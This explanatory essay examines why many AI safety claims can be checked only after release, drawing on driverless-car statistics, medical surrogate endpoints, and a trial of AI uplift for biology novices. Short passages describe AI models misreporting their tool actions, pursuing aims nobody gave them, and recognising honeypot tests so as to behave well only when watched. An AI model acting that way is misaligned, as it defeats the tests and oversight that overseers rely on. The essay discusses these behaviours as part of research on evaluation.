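# Safety evidence that arrives after an AI model is released

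## Which safety claims can be settled before release, and which cannot

Companies that build large AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, test each new model before release to learn how often it will do harm in use. No test before release can measure that directly, so developers measure something they expect to correlate with it and base the release decision partly on the result. They find out later, if at all, whether they were right.

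In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company spends March testing a new chatbot in 10,000 scripted conversations with imaginary users in a mental-health crisis, and the chatbot never encourages self-harm. The company releases the model in April. Over the summer tens of millions of people use it. A small share of them are in real crises, and some of their conversations run for weeks, longer than any of the scripted ones. In October the company replaces the model with a newer one. The following spring, researchers who have matched chat logs to hospital records publish their finding on whether people in crisis who used the chatbot came to more harm than similar people who did not. The company needed that finding when it released the model the previous April, and by now nobody can use the model.

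The *ground truth* is the real outcome that developers want a safety test to predict. In the example, it is the rate of harm that the researchers found among actual users. A *stand-in measure* is something a developer can measure before release and uses in place of the real outcome, such as the score on the 10,000 scripts. Medical researchers call this a surrogate endpoint, as when a drug company measures whether tumours shrink because survival takes too long to observe. *Resolution* is the act of comparing a prediction with the real outcome, or the moment when that comparison becomes possible, which in the example is about a year after release. *Uplift* is how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it, and it is the outcome behind much of the worry about AI and weapons. Measuring uplift requires testing people, some with the model and some without, so a score that the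 model earns working alone is a stand-in measure.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the usual procedure for testing dangerous abilities: developers list the ways a model could cause harm, design simpler "proxy" tasks for each, try to get the model to do them, and hold the model back if it succeeds. Failure on a proxy is reassuring only if success on it is *necessary* for success at the dangerous task, an assumption that often goes unstated. A model that fails a written quiz on laboratory protocols might still greatly help someone who describes a failed experiment and asks what went wrong, and the quiz result gives no reassurance about that kind of help.

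### Why the answers come late

The most familiar cause of delay is that some failures are rare. If a model does something terrible once in ten million conversations, ten thousand test conversations will almost certainly miss it, and only real use will produce enough conversations to reveal it. This delay may be short for a popular model, which can reach ten million conversations quickly.

Observing more users does not make slow harms appear sooner. For example, people who rely on a chatbot for company might drift away from their friends, or junior programmers who let a model write their code might never learn to find a bug. Observing a million users for one month will not show how two years of use affects one of them.

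Other harms depend on how people come to use the model, which the developer can only guess at. The clearest numbers here come from computer security. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, report that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a class of memory flaws known as buffer overflows on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Within months, another team, Project Naptime, put the same model inside better scaffolding, meaning the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. It then exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt, and all of them when it had several. Anyone who had relied on the 5% figure would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

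Some questions take a long time to answer only because the studies are slow. To measure how much AI helps novices with laboratory work, researchers have to recruit novices, assign them to work with or without AI, and wait while they learn to handle cells and reagents, as researchers did in one trial of AI help in biology. A developer could in principle finish such a trial before release, but would have to keep a finished model off the market while competitors sell theirs.

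The last cause, and the hardest to address, is that some failures become visible only if a disaster happens. If a company says its safeguards would stop a terrorist group from using its model to build a biological weapon, a year without such an attack is consistent with that claim, but it is almost as consistent with the safeguards being weak and nobody competent having tried yet.

Part of this last group also concerns harms that can begin before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a 2025 essay from a nonprofit that tests frontier models, lists three: thieves can steal a model while it is still inside the company, employees can misuse it, and AI agents working on internal projects can pursue aims that nobody gave them. Testing just before public release comes too late for all of these, so METR wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before wide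 internal use at the latest.

### What a clean record proves

The effect of rarity can be worked out exactly. Suppose a model does harm in any one conversation with probability *p*, and conversations are independent of one another. The chance that a single conversation passes without harm is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* in a row do is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Now suppose a tester has run *n* conversations and seen no harm. Which values of *p* can the tester rule out? By the usual 95% standard, those so high that a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The borderline value satisfies

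(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the *rule of three*, if no events occur in *n* trials, the true rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The company in the example, with its 10,000 clean scripts, can therefore put the rate of harmful replies below about 3 in 10,000. If real users in crisis hold a million conversations with the chatbot in a month, a rate just under that bound would mean nearly 300 harmful replies, and the test could not rule this out. The company would need three million clean scripts to lower the bound to one in a million.

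The scripts would also need to resemble real conversations, and here the calculation makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The rule assumes that trials are independent and come from the same population as the cases of interest. Ten thousand scripts that twenty writers produced from five templates provide much less information than conversations with ten thousand strangers would. The bound also applies only to the failure rate in scripts, and extending it to the public is a separate step that the formula doesn't cover.

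### 275 million miles

Driverless cars illustrate the rule, and outsiders can check the record because miles and crashes are easy to count. By 2015 Google's experimental fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles with trained operators at the wheel and had been in 11 crashes, two of them with injuries. That was too few miles to draw any conclusions about injuries or deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles would be enough.

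Kalra and Paddock used the record of human drivers as their benchmark. In 2013, American drivers killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a trial, the rule of three gives 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover that distance without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. Injuries are about seventy times as common, so the same fleet would need only 3.9 million miles without one, or two months of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not supply the evidence on deaths before the cars went on sale.

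Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, has since driven those miles after release. It counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, across Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The question of injuries is now very nearly settled, but the question of deaths is still open, even though the total is within 2% of RAND's figure.

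Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They had roughly 180 such crashes, while human drivers would have had a little over 1,000 over the same distance, far too large a difference to be chance. Waymo raised the human figure because drivers never report about a third of injury crashes to the police. That correction is a national estimate and may not fit each city, but no plausible error in it would close the gap. The rate of airbag deployments, which Waymo did not adjust for underreporting, was also 82% lower.

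An outside check supports the same conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reviewed the federal crash reports by hand, removed duplicates, and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's driverless cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The abstract of the underlying study, *Rise of the machines*, adds that highly automated cars were seldom the striking vehicle. The check is not fully independent, because the mileage comes from Waymo. It also came out in July 2026, a year and a half after the driving it covers ended and six years after Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix.

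The question cannot be answered yet for the other robotaxi companies. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but calculating a crash rate also requires the miles driven. The law requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. The delay is due to the other companies not publishing data they already have, rather than to a statistical limit.

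The comparison is harder for deaths because they are rare. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. By the rule of three, zero deaths when three are expected is just enough to show a difference. A single death would make the evidence insufficient, because a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have one death or none over this distance about a fifth of the time by chance. With one death, the required distance rises from 275 million miles to roughly 435 million.

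The record includes at least one death. *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, mentions a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, who died after the motorcycle ran into the back of a Waymo and was then struck by another car. A former Waymo adviser judged that the company was apparently not to blame, but the statistics include crashes regardless of fault, for both human drivers and Waymo. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. That crash happened after the June cut-off and outside the five areas that Waymo analysed. Because the expected total is only three, counting or excluding a single case like this can change the result.

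The benchmarks also differ. RAND's figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles covers all roads and vehicles in the country, including freeways and motorcycles, while Waymo's analysis covers city surface streets and compares its cars with local human drivers. Driving 275 million miles without a death would only support the claim that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock estimate that measuring the death rate to within 20% of its true value would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing a 20% improvement on human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it if it is real, would take about 11 billion. A larger improvement would show up sooner, but Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to report a statistically significant result on deaths.

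In the meantime, Waymo offers indirect evidence about deaths. Its cars have had about 3 crashes causing "serious injury or worse", a category that includes deaths, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A fleet with a twentieth of the serious crashes probably has fewer fatal ones too. This inference could be wrong if driverless cars had an unusual fault that killed people more often than it injured them, and Waymo cites this kind of possibility as its reason for counting deaths and serious injuries together.

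### Sorting claims by when the answer comes

Claims about AI models also differ in how soon they can be checked. Some are like claims about injury crashes, others are like claims about deaths, which take longer to check, and a few are harder to check than either. The table sorts them by the earliest point at which anyone could compare the claim with the real outcome.

| When the answer comes | Example | What a developer can honestly claim on release day |
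|---|---|---|
| Before release | The model can exploit a known kind of software flaw | "It can do this, at least this well." If the attempt failed: "Our testers could not get it to do this with these tools." |
| Within weeks | How often the model says it has run a check that it never ran, in ordinary use | A predicted rate with a margin of error, and the date on which the developer will compare it with real traffic |
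| Within months or years | Whether the model gives novices uplift at laboratory work; whether heavy users become dependent on it | The result on the stand-in measure, under that name, and which study will test it and when |
| Only by a catastrophe | Whether the safeguards would stop a capable group from using the model to build a weapon of mass killing | Which attacks the safeguards withstood, and why the developer thinks the remaining chance is low |
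| Never cleanly | Whether the model has aims that would lead it to do harm in a situation unlike any test | "We looked in these ways and found no sign of it." |

The top row covers less than it seems to. When a model completes a task, the tester knows that it can, but a failure shows only that this attempt failed, and the buffer-overflow case shows how little that may mean. Barnett and Thiergart write that tests give a lower bound on what a model can do, never an upper one. They allow an exception, in principle, for misuse by people. If the testers are better at drawing out dangerous abilities than any likely attacker, their failure is good evidence that attackers will fail too. Testers might have this advantage because they work with a version of the model that has had no safety training, while the public gets a monitored one. The exception no longer holds once somebody steals or publishes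 the model, and it was never strong against a hostile state with its own experts.

A claim belongs in the second row only if the behaviour is common enough to appear in a few weeks of traffic and plain enough for a person or program to recognise in the logs. The predictions made for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 before its release were of this sort. How long a claim takes to settle depends heavily on its exact wording. "The model rarely misreports its work" can be checked within a month, but "Users are not misled in ways that cost them money" takes far longer because the logs do not show what users did next.

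For the third row, developers may overstate their evidence by treating the stand-in as the outcome. A developer can report that its model scored poorly on a biology quiz, but that score doesn't show that the model gives novices no meaningful help, because the quiz didn't test people using the model.

If each year counts as one trial in the fourth row, then by the rule of three the world would need about 300 years without a catastrophe, with the same safeguards and attackers throughout, to show from experience alone that the yearly chance is below 1%. Two years without an incident are therefore almost no evidence about risks of this size. A developer can offer indirect evidence: attempts it caught, safeguards that held when hired attackers tried to break them, and an account of the steps an attacker would need and where each would go wrong. Such evidence can be good, but the conclusion it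 supports is a judgement, and a careful developer presents it that way.

The last row differs from the fourth in that even a bad event might not settle the claim. If an AI agent deletes a company's records, the cause may be a hidden aim, a clumsy instruction or an ordinary bug, and investigators may never agree on which. Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. Testers sometimes set up "honeypots", situations in which a model could do harm and seems to be unobserved. Harmful behaviour there reveals a problem, but a model that declines to do harm may be well-meaning or may have recognised the test. Barnett and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that testers had no robust way, even in theory, to tell these two possibilities apart. Their argument covers tests of behaviour, and would not apply to a method that could reliably identify a model's aims from its internal workings.

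### Control is easiest when least is known

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now known as Collingridge's dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is cheap to change, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, people and firms depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Drug regulators face a version of this dilemma whenever they approve a medicine based on a surrogate endpoint.

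The day before release, an AI developer can still delay the model, retrain it, add safeguards or drop it, and the disruption falls mostly on the developer. A year later, the same changes would also disrupt companies that have built products on the model and users who have formed habits around it. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, copies are on machines all over the world and it cannot recall them.

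Collingridge advised preferring choices that can be reversed. Kalra and Paddock recommended a similar approach for driverless cars, with pilot studies, scheduled reviews, and rules that regulators intend from the start to revise. Waymo expanded roughly this way, from Phoenix in 2020 to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. Going city by city works well for harms that show up in a small fleet. If Waymo's cars had been injuring people at twice the human rate, the company could have found out within a few million miles in Phoenix, when it could still easily have parked the whole fleet. The approach helps much less with deaths, because learning anything about them takes hundreds of millions of miles, and by then the company is no longer running a pilot. Evidence about rare harms from AI models likewise appears only at the scale of use where withdrawing the model is most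 disruptive.

Collingridge was thinking of technologies that stay the same long enough for evidence about their effects to accumulate. Frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, are often replaced within months. OpenAI opened GPT-4.5 to outside developers in February 2025 and ended their access that July. A year-long study of its effects on users that began on the first day would have finished more than half a year after developers lost access. In contrast, a three-year drug trial produces evidence about a molecule that doctors are still prescribing when the trial ends.

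Waymo also has this problem, and deals with it by pooling data. Its 271 million miles come from a long series of software releases, which it adds together because any single release has too few miles for a firm result. Vehicle safety researchers do this routinely, sometimes across manufacturers. But the total reflects the whole series and is a poor guide to the latest release. If that release caused injuries at twice the fleet's usual rate, then after ten million miles it would have added about seven extra crashes to a total of around 180, too few to notice in the overall figure. To judge the safety of a new release, Waymo relies on its checks before release, which are again stand-in measures.

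Pooling evidence across versions makes sense to the extent that the versions are alike. Successive versions of one company's driving software may well be. Successive AI models can differ a good deal in their capabilities, training and users, so a reassuring result about last year's model may be weak evidence about this year's. Knowledge of how well a test predicts outcomes lasts longer. If the March score and the following spring's outcome agree for one model, and again for the two or three after it, then the same score for the next model is some evidence on the day of release. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) observed that forecasts of what future models could do had no such track record, and that there might not be enough generations of models left to build one before models became dangerous.

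## Checking a stand-in measure against the real outcome

For decades, medical researchers have been building such track records for surrogate endpoints. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials use a surrogate endpoint as their main measure, depending on the field and the definition. Some of these endpoints have failed badly, and a failure from 1989 shows why a strong correlation is not enough.

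### Tracking the outcome and changing it

A trustworthy stand-in measure meets two requirements: people with worse readings tend to have worse outcomes, and changing the measure also changes the outcome. Grey hair meets the first requirement, since people with grey hair are on average closer to death than people without it, but it fails the second because dyeing it doesn't prolong life.

Researchers can check the first requirement just by watching patients, but the second is harder to check. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes*, a guide in the medical journal JAMA, gives an example from cancer. Patients whose tumours shrink on a drug live longer than patients whose tumours do not. Doctors often conclude from this that shrinkage is a valid stand-in for survival, a kind of inference that statisticians have long warned against. The patients whose tumours shrank may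 have had milder disease from the start, and might have lived longer on any drug. To find out whether shrinking tumours prolongs life, researchers have to compare whole trials and see whether the drugs that shrink more tumours also add more months. The guide discusses a review that did this with 24 trials.

The statistician Ross Prentice put a strict version of the second requirement into symbols in 1989. If *Z* is the treatment, *S* the stand-in and *T* the true outcome, then *S* is a perfect stand-in only if

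P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*).

The equation means that once a doctor knows a patient's reading on the stand-in, learning whether the patient took the drug should not change the doctor's estimate of the outcome. The equation fails if the drug helps or harms the patient in some way that the stand-in doesn't capture.

### A drug that worked on the stand-in

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly than those who don't. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether three drugs that suppress the extra beats would also prevent deaths.

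The investigators first gave each patient a drug and used a heart monitor to see whether it suppressed the extra beats. It did in 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%), and only those patients entered the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned to the active drug or a placebo. The drugs had therefore already worked, by the stand-in measure, in every patient whose survival the trial compared.

According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide (7.7%) died over an average of ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The drugs multiplied the risk of death by 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), causing about 47 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients treated. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among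 743 on placebo.

In Prentice's terms, a patient whose heart beat regularly because of flecainide was in more danger than a patient with the same monitor reading who was not taking the drug. The investigators could not explain how the drugs killed people. Milder heart trouble was equally common in both groups, so watching for it would have given doctors no warning. Without a placebo group, the deaths would have given them little warning either, because doctors could easily have attributed 56 deaths among 730 heart patients to heart disease.

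A safety test for AI can stop tracking the real risk once a developer acts on the score. For example, a developer might train a model until it fails a biology quiz, but the model may remain just as useful to beginners. A score can also overstate the risk. Newer models may keep improving on the quiz while beginners using them hardly improve, because something the quiz does not measure is holding the beginners back. In 2025 one AI company had to make a decision without knowing whether this was happening.

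### Anthropic decides without the answer

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which requires stronger safeguards than the ASL-2 level used for earlier models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company wrote for itself, ties safeguards to thresholds of dangerous ability, chiefly the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

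Anthropic said it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3. It had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not, but had warned that a model in the near future might. Its policy allows it to apply a higher standard than it is sure a model needs, and doing so early gave it time to test and refine the safeguards before they became essential. It might remove or adjust them if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

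The most visible safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate programs that check users' messages and the model's replies and block a narrow class of information about weapons. They used extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic also protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, to stop thieves from copying the model and running it without the classifiers.

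The benchmark evidence looked worrying because OpenAI's model o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an essay by Luca Righetti for METR. Developers could cite a model's score as reassurance when it was below the experts' scores. They could not do that with a high score, but a high score did not show that a beginner using the model could do anything in a laboratory that they couldn't do without it.

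*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median respondent did not expect models to match such a team until after 2030. The study then gave virologists the test to get a human score, and found that models had already passed that score.

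Taken literally, the two results together raise the estimated risk fivefold. But the specialists were imagining a world, probably some years off, in which models had all the listed abilities. They may have assumed that a model with that score would also be a capable laboratory coach, and the survey did not test that assumption. With safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, the specialists' estimate fell back to 0.4%.

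### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran a trial with beginners in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

The team recruited 153 people with almost no hands-on laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but one group of 76 had AI tools blocked, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI, then attended up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025.

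The participants worked alone on five tasks, ranging from basic measurement to producing a low-risk virus. Three formed the core of the trial because they represent skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff gave the participants goals and safety training but no methods, and let them try as often as they liked.

The participants knew whether they had AI, but the people judging their work didn't, because two coordinators collected the samples under code names and mixed the groups together before passing them on. The team registered the trial before it began, naming completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome, and registered its plan of analysis before learning who was in which group. These steps matter because one of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own industry body. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority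 over the design.

In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

### Nine successes

The trial had only nine successes in total. The AI group succeeded 0.79 times as often as the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they found, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

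The results for the separate tasks are more informative because more people completed them. The AI group did better on four of the five. The widest gap was in keeping cells alive, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a difference that met the standard (P = 0.025), but excluding people who left early weakens the protection of random assignment.

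When the team split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed the step in 21 cases. These 21 results are not independent. Anyone who reaches the sixth step of a task has already completed the first five, so a few able people in one group can raise its figures at every step. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Their statistical model allows for differences between people and tasks, but they chose it after seeing the data. AI probably helped beginners somewhat in mid-2025, though the data make a very large effect unlikely.

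The participants' accounts fit this. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, the people using AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial is much closer than a quiz to the outcome that matters, but it is still a stand-in. The staff supplied the laboratory and the materials, and the participants practised separate skills without having to combine them in one project. An attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials and combine the skills alone, but could take longer than the trial's eight weeks.

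### What forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked 77 people to forecast the results before anyone knew them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares three groups, including "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. The table shows median forecasts of the share of novices who would complete the core tasks.

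| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | between the other groups | between the other groups |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off. The groups are small, but the order held in more than 75% of the random resamplings that Parry and colleagues ran. Virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

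The groups rank differently when judged on how much they expected AI to help. The virologists' medians imply that AI would multiply success by about 1.3, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. The trial's later estimate for a typical task was 1.4, which is closer to the virologists' figure. The medians for all 77 people imply a factor of 2.25, which is still within the trial's interval, since that extends to 2.62. The trial clearly showed that forecasters had expected too many beginners to succeed, but it is weaker evidence that they had overestimated the relative benefit of AI.

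Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters for the probability that in 2028 a human-caused outbreak would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. Three months later they told the forecasters the trial's results, and 65 forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, though this is hard to interpret because the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the results.

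The estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2% after this surprise, perhaps because beginners' laboratory skill is just one part of the risk. Someone also has to want to cause an outbreak, and that person may not be a beginner. The forecasters said that if a future trial found 25% of beginners succeeding with AI and 5% without, their estimate would be 0.7% (the median answer). They therefore expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to roughly double the risk of an outbreak.

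### Were the safeguards needed?

The trial provides a fairly direct argument that Anthropic's safeguards were unnecessary. Participants could use several models, including Claude Opus 4 with its classifiers off. For beginners, this came close to testing the effect of releasing the model without those classifiers, and few beginners succeeded with or without AI.

The ASL-3 standard is meant to hold against "sophisticated non-state attackers", but the trial tested undergraduates. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors wrongly extended the result of CAST, which studied heart-attack survivors with frequent extra beats, to people with quite different heart conditions. Similarly, a trial of beginners doesn't show how much a model would help a trained biologist with one difficult step. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, considers studies of expert teams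 essential but much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define.

The decision also has to be judged by what Anthropic could have known in May 2025. The survey gives some idea of this because informed people, asked shortly afterwards, expected AI to raise beginners' success from 12% to 27%. Given that expectation, it was reasonable to accept some extra computing and some wrongly blocked questions. Almost any precaution can be excused as right given what was known, but the defence is more convincing here because Anthropic said in advance that a reassuring finding might lead it to relax the safeguards, although in its announcement it set no date for deciding and named no study that would settle the matter.

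The trial's result was going out of date by the time it could have influenced that choice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They looked at a planning stage of one core task, where participants had to choose materials and a method before starting the practical work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as asking for the right materials, but only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that poor practical skills were the main obstacle.

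But many of the 56 had asked for several materials, and only some of those were right. According to the notebooks, just 29 people used both the right materials and a workable method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implied. Much of the failure therefore happened during planning, where the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

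Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. If all of them had planned correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This rough estimate is probably too high, since people who spot bad advice may also be better at the practical work. It also covers only one of the three core tasks. In another, just 18% of the AI group succeeded, so better planning in the first task might have added few people to the four who completed all three.

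Other studies of uplift also find that AI helps most with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave beginners biology problems to solve on screen, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that had expert scores. The models often did even better when working alone, so the beginners were not getting all the help the models could give.

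The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since late 2023 and gathered its findings in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. AISI also found that beginners can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. That is more worrying than Active Site's headline result but does not contradict it, because uplift compares how people do with AI to how they do without it, and more than half of Active Site's internet group also kept their cells alive without AI.

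A trial cannot show much about what AI adds when the task is too hard for nearly everyone. Active Site had this problem, and so did RAND's study of computer attacks, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. In the RAND study, AI mostly made no statistically significant difference to whether people could complete a whole attack, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without it.

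Biologists disagree about how much the difficulty of hands-on laboratory work protects against misuse. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills, and that biosecurity professionals may be relying too heavily on lack of experience to stop people. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, but the forecasting survey gives some reason for caution, because virologists with similar experience greatly overestimated what beginners could do in eight weeks. AI still seems to help professional scientists less with laboratory experiments than with other work, according to a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

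A repeat of the trial with 2026 models would help more than any of these studies. None seems to have appeared by early December 2026, though Active Site has committed to running one. The forecasters' median prediction is 7% success in the AI group, with the middle half of forecasts between 6% and 7.5%. That range is very narrow given that the same panel overestimated the first result about fivefold, and the models' advice has since improved, which is a reason to expect a higher rate.

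On this evidence, Anthropic's decision was sound, even if Opus 4 would have given beginners little help without the classifiers. The trial would have been a poor reason to drop the safeguards from later models, because it did not cover experts and some of the model mistakes that hindered beginners have since disappeared.

### Regular trials to check the quick tests

Righetti points out that a company usually has a few days to a few weeks between finishing training and releasing a model. The study's laboratory sessions alone took eight weeks, and four people had worked on the project for more than a year. Four leading models came out during the study. The team gave participants two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but added the second only in the final week.

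Money was a smaller obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, and Righetti puts the cost of two well-known biology benchmarks at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. A benchmark can be used to test many models, but Righetti points out that models now outscore experts on most new benchmarks within months, and after that a benchmark can no longer rule out danger. Skilled staff are harder to find than money, so Righetti wants permanent teams that can run one trial after another.

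Under this proposal, companies would keep running quick benchmarks on every model before release. Independent teams would also run a full trial perhaps twice a year and use the results to check how far the benchmarks can be trusted. Developers would learn to take high scores seriously if beginners' success kept rising along with the scores, and to discount them if scores rose by a third but beginners' success did not change.

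A trial would need a separate group for each model to show whether higher-scoring models help people more. Active Site let participants switch freely among models, so its trial produced one result for all of them together. Each group would also need more than 75 people, which proved too few to measure even one effect precisely. Without separate groups, each trial adds one data point to the comparison, and at two trials a year it would take twelve years to match the 24 trials in the cancer review.

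Righetti limits the scheme to releases that are meaningfully reversible. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds more uplift than expected, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The scheme fails if the possible harm in those months is too great, if the next trial is too far away, or if the company publishes the model's weights.

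## Registering a prediction before release

A late result can correct a quick test only if somebody wrote down beforehand what the test implied. Without that record, a developer that finds twice as much of some harm as it expected can decide afterwards that it had expected about that much. A *registered prediction* is a forecast filed with a date, a fixed measuring method and a scoring rule before anyone has seen the outcome. Medical researchers have long registered trials for this reason, and Active Site did the same with its laboratory study. In March 2026 OpenAI registered the first such forecasts of a model's misbehaviour, covering 20 things GPT-5.4 might do wrong in ordinary use.

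### From a vague sentence to a forecast

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) concludes from one group of tests that the release was "unlikely to produce very significant increases in disallowed or misaligned behavior". This prediction is hard to prove wrong because it doesn't specify how large an increase would be very significant, over what period, or how to count the behavior. After release, extremist replies were 5.6 times as common as with the previous model, and replies that misreport what a tool did were about three times as common. Someone could still defend the prediction by pointing out that both remained below 0.3% of all replies.

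The same card has the numbers needed to write a better sentence. It lists the share of replies that do not break the hate policy as 99.9729% for GPT-5.2 and 99.9799% for GPT-5.4. That is 27.1 and 20.1 violations per 100,000 replies, so OpenAI was forecasting a fall. The table restates this forecast as a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. The 5% probability, the outside judge and the publication date are invented for illustration.

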